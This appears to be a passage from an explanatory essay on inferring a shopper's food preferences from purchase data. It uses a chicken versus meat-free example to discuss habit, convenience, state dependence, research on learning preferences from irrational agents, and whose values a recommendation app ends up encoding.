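D is the language model's estimate of the probability that the answer is biased, t is a threshold, and k controls how sharply b falls as D passes t. With k = 10 and t = 0.5 (invented values), an answer with a D of 0.9 gets a b of 0.02, and one with a D of 0.1 gets 0.98.

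Now suppose the language model flags every chicken purchase at 90% and every meat-free purchase at 10%. The 44 chicken purchases then have almost no effect on the estimate, and the lead that best fits the receipts is about −2.6. The app infers that the shopper strongly prefers the meat-free pieces and would buy chicken only 7% of the time if she were thinking clearly. This is also far from the truth, because her concern about animals is worth only 1.0 point.

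The method is meant to be able to overturn a majority in this way. Horter and colleagues built training data in which the simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one, and lowering b equally for all comparisons could not have reversed that preference. But their language model was systematically wrong about some biases, and they corrected it with 20 labelled examples per bias. To label such examples for chicken, someone would first have to decide whether this shopper ought to buy it.

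### Discarding purchases

Throwing away the 44 chicken purchases because habit or taste produced them would have much the same effect as flagging them. The designers could avoid this by selecting trips by situation rather than by product. For example, they might keep only her trips to shops she had never visited before, whether or not she bought chicken.

That rule is sound, but it wastes data. If habit and convenience have no effect in a new shop, chicken's lead there is 1.5 − 1.0, or 0.5, and she buys it 62% of the time. If six of the 50 trips were to new shops, she would buy chicken on about four of them. That result is compatible with a true chance of buying chicken anywhere between about 22% and 96%, so the app would learn very little.

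Discarding all of a customer's choices doesn't make the app neutral either. It still has to suggest dinner, so it will fall back on a starting assumption chosen by its designers or on what other customers buy, and most of them eat meat.

### Giving each driver its own term

The remaining policy is to estimate each line of the table separately. A single share of 88% isn't enough for this, because infinitely many combinations of four numbers add up to 2.0. The app needs data from trips on which some of the influences were different.

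In a new shop where both products are equally easy to find, only taste and concern affect her choice, and her share of chicken is 62%. If she also found the meat-free pieces just as tasty, only concern would affect it, and the share would be 27%, so her concern would be visible in her purchases for the first time.

Without that last step, the app can't detect it. Suppose another shopper has the same habit and convenience scores but likes chicken only 0.5 points better and has no concern about animals. The table compares her with the original shopper. The row about default choices assumes that the app puts one product in the basket in advance, and that chicken gets its 0.5 points for convenience only because it is that product.

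| Situation | Taste 1.5, concern 1.0 | Taste 0.5, no concern |
|---|---|---|
| Usual shop | 88% | 88% |
| Meat-free pieces become the default | 73% | 73% |
| Price cut on meat-free pieces worth 1 point | 73% | 73% |
| New shop, equally convenient | 62% | 62% |
| New shop, equally convenient and equally tasty | 27% | 50% |

From receipts in the first four situations, the app can infer that taste exceeds concern by 0.5 points, but not how large either is. Taste of 3.0 and concern of 2.5 would fit just as well. To tell a 27% chance from a 50% chance with no more than a one-in-twenty risk of error either way, the app would need about 45 purchases between equally tasty options from the same person, or most of a year of weekly shopping. It could get there sooner by pooling similar customers, but it would have to assume that they all have the same level of concern.

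Equal taste is also the hardest condition to create, since the existing studies at equal price never established that participants liked the products equally. An app could vary concern instead by offering chicken from a farm the shopper doesn't object to. If that removed her concern completely, the first shopper's share of chicken in her usual shop would rise from 88% to 95%, while the second shopper's would not change. But people expect such chicken to taste better, so the app might attribute an effect of expected taste to concern.

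Moving the default gives the cleanest estimate of convenience. If the app chooses at random which product goes into the basket first, the shopper's tastes and morals are the same on average in both conditions. A fall from 88% to 73% means the lead fell from 2.0 to 1.0, so the default shifts the lead by 0.5 points in either direction.

Price changes let the app express the other scores in money. If an 80p discount on the meat-free pieces lowers chicken's lead by 1 point, her habit and her concern for animals are each worth 80p a trip. The app can also use price changes to test whether adding up points is the right model. She might instead take the chicken without looking on 76% of trips and be indifferent between the products on the other 24%, which would also give chicken an 88% share. A 1-point discount would then lower that share only to 82%, and a 3-point discount only to 77%, because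 she wouldn't notice the discount on most trips. If she weighed both products every time, the 3-point discount would lower it to 27%.

### Separating habit from taste in purchase records

The habit score in the example is fixed, but habit depends on what a person has done before. A more realistic version adds 1.0 point to whichever product the shopper bought last time. If she last bought chicken, its lead is still 2.0 and her chance of buying it again is 88%. If she last bought the meat-free pieces, the point goes to them, the lead is 0, and her chance of buying chicken is 50%. A shopper with no habits who likes chicken 2.0 points better has an 88% chance of buying it either way. An app could therefore look for habit by checking whether the last purchase predicts the next one, as economists do with sales records.

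Economists who study repeat purchases call this state dependence, and they have found it easy to confuse with stable differences in taste. In a group of shoppers without any habits, half might like chicken and buy it 90% of the time, while the other half buy it 10% of the time. Among those who bought chicken last week, 82% would buy it this week, compared with 18% of those who didn't. The records would seem to show a strong habit, but last week's purchase only indicates which kind of shopper each person probably is.

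Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, uses urns of red and black balls to explain why people repeat their choices. Each person draws a ball at every opportunity and acts, for example by buying chicken, if it is red. People may repeat themselves because some urns always contain more red balls than others. Or everyone may start with the same urn, and each red ball drawn adds more red balls for next time. Past acts cause later ones only in this second case. Heckman also describes urns whose contents drift at random, whatever the person draws. An example would be a shopper who buys chicken for a month because her brother is staying with her.

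To tell these cases apart, researchers need to follow the same people over time and compare each person with herself. Heckman took this approach to married women's employment. He found that past work made later work more likely for women past their childbearing years. Methods that handled differences between women poorly greatly exaggerated this effect. Similarly, marketing researchers' estimates of state dependence in shopping data shrink, though not to zero, when their models allow for more differences in taste between shoppers.

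Temporary discounts help to rule out a drifting urn. If a shop cuts the price of the meat-free pieces for one randomly chosen week, it causes some purchases that have nothing to do with the shopper's mood or her visitors. If the people who took up the offer are more likely to buy the pieces after the price has gone back up, then buying them must have changed something. That something could still be several things. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, tested three in records of packaged groceries:

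- Loyalty, where buying a product makes people like it more.
- Search, where people don't look at other products because looking takes effort.
- Learning, where people stay with what they know because they are unsure how good the alternatives are.

People in the data tended to repeat purchases, even after the researchers allowed for differences in taste between people and changes in taste over time. The pattern was consistent with loyalty but not with search or learning.

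This work concerns brand choice, and someone might switch brands of margarine more readily than she gives up meat. It also can't show that habit doesn't reflect what the shopper values, because the records show that last week's purchase affects this week's, but not whether she would be sorry to lose the habit.

A practical difficulty is that purchase records start in the middle of people's lives. An app has no data on what a customer bought before she installed it, so a preference learner using its records has to guess how strong her habit was at the start. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (2020), Simonov, Dubé and colleagues show that common simple guesses can distort the estimated effect of habit, even when the records are fairly long. The error can be as large as a factor of 2 to 2.5. Their method avoids this by assuming that prices and purchases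 have settled into a stable pattern. That is plausible for long-established groceries but less so for plant-based meat, because the products have changed a good deal in recent years.

### Programs that allow for imperfect choosers

Machine-learning researchers came to the same problem later. Evans and colleagues simulated a diner who probably preferred the vegetarian café but mostly ended up at the doughnut shop, in an early attempt to build a particular weakness, hyperbolic discounting, into the learner's model of people. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of something d days away by 1 + k·d, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 compared with 3.23). But $100 today is worth far more than $110 tomorrow (100 compared with 55), so a person who plans to wait changes her mind when the day comes. In the same way, a shopper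 can plan a week of lentils on Sunday and buy chicken on Thursday.

Evans and colleagues distinguished people who foresee that they will give in to temptation from people who don't. In their simulation, Alice takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Beth's detour is better evidence of what she wants than her lunches are, because she would have no reason to take it unless she preferred the café and expected to be tempted. Similarly, a shopper who starts ordering her groceries online to avoid walking past the chicken reveals a concern that her earlier purchases didn't show. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites earlier research which found that people's irrationality can help a program infer what they want, provided that the program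 models the irrationality correctly.

The simulated diner had no preferences except those stipulated, so Evans and colleagues compared their program with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three meals, 54% thought the diner preferred the café, close to the 59% probability that the program gave. This shows that people make the inference too, but because the judges split almost evenly, it is little evidence that the inference is right.

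In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) warned that a program could infer the wrong preferences if it assumed the wrong human bias. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that attributes this to impatience might conclude that he enjoys writing through the night. The researchers instead tried letting a neural network learn how a chooser makes decisions. They tested this on 12 simulated agents, including impatient, short-sighted, overconfident and random ones, that moved around a grid with rewards on some squares. They scored each program by how much reward it could collect using the preferences it had inferred.

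| What the program assumed about the chooser | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Always makes the best choice | 67.0% |
| Makes random errors, as in the choice formula | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks where the researchers supplied the true rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned without true rewards, starting from a near-perfect chooser | 86.4% |
| Learned without true rewards or that starting point | 2.6% |

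Learning the weakness worked better than assuming purely random errors, but only when the program had some information or assumption to constrain it. Without that, it learned almost nothing. Shah and colleagues also found that their neural network planned imprecisely, which lost more than learning the weakness gained. For a simulated agent that always chose well, an exact model of the decision process got 98.1% of the reward, while the networks got about 87%.

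A grocery app could estimate how much habit and inattention affect a shopper's choices by looking at purchases where it is fairly safe to say what she wants. If she keeps buying one brand of bin bags when an identical brand costs less, the reason is mostly habit or inattention, and few people have moral views about bin bags. The app could then apply that estimate to her chicken purchases. Marketing researchers have found that households prone to repeat purchases in one category tend to be so in others, which gives this approach some support, although the strength varies between categories. Shah and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that people make decisions in the same way across different tasks, since a person may buy bin bags out of habit but think carefully about dinner.

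*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the chooser already knows what she likes, and considers a program that watches her while she is still finding out. What the program can infer depends on how she learns. If we know only that her average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero, the program can find the best option for her by copying her latest choice, but it can't work out how much better that option is. If she instead chooses by the formula with a fixed b, and her estimates of the scores approach the true ones, the program can also work out how much better each option is than the others, by matching scores to how often she picks each one.

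Both assumptions fail for a shopper who has always bought chicken and never tried the meat-free pieces. She isn't learning which she prefers, because she has tried only one of them. More than half of the students surveyed at the Los Angeles dining hall never tried the plant-based beef, so such shoppers are probably common.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a person who may misread her own experience. She tries options, notes whether each turned out well, and chooses more often what she believes is best. If she enjoys 90% of her chicken dinners and 70% of her meat-free ones, but notices only 60% of the good dinners of each kind, she will behave exactly like someone who notices every good dinner and enjoys 54% and 42%. Biechy and colleagues prove that no program given only her choices can tell the two people apart better than by guessing, however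 many choices it has. By the same arithmetic, a shopper who really enjoyed 90% of meat-free dinners and 70% of chicken dinners, but overlooked 40% of the good meat-free ones, would buy as if she liked chicken better.

Intervening can help detect a bias that depends on what a person already believes. Someone with confirmation bias discounts bad experiences with a product she trusts, so she will keep choosing it after a run of failures that would make an unbiased person give it up. The stale popcorn experiment had much the same logic, with habit in place of belief. Biechy and colleagues show that researchers can identify the biased person with as little error as they like if the run of failures is long enough. But the test can fail for a fixed bias, such as overlooking 40% of good dinners, because someone with that bias notices every bad dinner and gives up just as an unbiased person would.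 A grocery app also shouldn't spoil people's dinners to study them, although it could look at what customers did after a bad batch.

These results are all theorems or simulations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses recorded choices from language models that were told what to prefer and then played economic games. A program that estimated preferences and decision errors together predicted new choices better than one that assumed perfect choices based on the instructed preferences, and better than one that kept those preferences and adjusted only the amount of noise. This supports representing errors separately from preferences, but language models following instructions are a poor substitute for people buying food.

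### What no amount of behaviour can settle

All of these methods assume something about how people turn preferences into choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that they must. For any behaviour and any set of preferences, some decision process would lead a person with those preferences to behave that way. We could reverse every score in the example, so that the shopper dislikes the taste of chicken and is glad when animals suffer, and assume that she tends to choose whatever she likes least. This would fit all her receipts and all five rows of the table of situations.

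The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work either, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that she has no preferences and just does what she does. They conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which it can't get from observation.

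Nobody seriously believes the reversed story about the shopper, because we assume that people mostly try to get what they want. With this mild assumption and the assumption that the scores add up, we can measure habit and convenience by how choices change when defaults move or new shops open. But these assumptions do not settle whether the app should give her what habit, taste or convenience leads her to buy.

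### Whose values the app ends up with

Even if the app has learned all the scores in the example correctly, its recommendation still depends on which terms the designers include.

| Terms counted | Chicken's lead | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| All four | +2.0 | Chicken |
| Taste and concern | +0.5 | Chicken |
| Concern only | −1.0 | Meat-free pieces |

Leaving out habit and convenience doesn't change the recommendation, but leaving out taste reverses it. A designer who classifies taste as a bias, like habit, has therefore decided the matter for her, even though she may readily say that she values a good dinner. The designer would describe this as correcting her errors, but the app would be replacing her values with the designer's.

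Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give "moral values are more important than taste-based preferences" as one assumption that programmers would have to add, because a program can't learn it from behaviour. Many people would accept it as a general principle, but it doesn't follow that slight moral unease should outweigh a great deal of pleasure. In the example, the shopper's own weights put taste ahead by 0.5.

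Discounting habit has risks too. The woman who has cooked lentils for twenty years began doing so out of concern for animals. Suppose the habit now adds 1.0 point in favour of lentils, convenience adds 0.5, and her remaining active concern about animals adds another 0.5, while she still finds chicken 1.0 point tastier. Lentils lead by 1.0, and she chooses them 73% of the time. An app that removed habit and convenience as biases would put chicken ahead by 0.5 and start suggesting it to her. Most people who favour discounting a meat eater's habits would think this a mistake. A designer who wants to discount the meat eater's habits but respect hers needs a reason other than approving of what she eats.

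Taking all purchases at face value also involves a value judgment, because it counts a shopper's concern for animals only to the extent that she acts on it despite habit, a default she didn't choose, and an app that lists chicken first. For people trying to eat less meat, an app that learned preferences this way would keep recommending the meals they regret.

Estimating the terms also gives a company information that it could misuse. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that recommends one video a day from 1,000, where each video has some features that people value and others, such as cliff-hangers, that merely keep them watching. When the service knew everything about its users and tried to maximise completed videos, users finished 77% of them but were worse off than if they had done something else, at −2.4 on the researchers' scale. When it chose the videos users would most enjoy, they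 finished only 46% but scored about +3. The harm is partly built into the simulation, because the researchers assumed that cliff-hangers have no value to anyone. Still, a supermarket that knew exactly how much more a customer would pay out of habit could raise the price of her usual chicken by nearly that much without losing her.

The most defensible policy for a grocery app is to give each driver its own term and to count taste unless the shopper says otherwise. But habit and convenience depend partly on the app's own layout, and the app shouldn't treat the effect of its defaults as evidence of what she wants. If none of her trips separate taste from concern, the app should keep both explanations of her choices, one with taste at 1.5 and concern at 1.0 and the other with taste at 0.5 and no concern. Both lead to the same dinner recommendation today, but the recommendations would differ once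 there was a meat-free product she liked as much as chicken.

The app can also ask her. If she says she would like to eat less chicken, it can put the meat-free pieces in her basket by default and tell her so. Her answer might reflect a passing mood or a wish to sound kind, but she can take the pieces out, and after a few weeks the app can compare what she said with what she chose under the new default. If she keeps the pieces and orders them again, the change probably suited her. If she swaps them for chicken every time, the app should go back to suggesting chicken.
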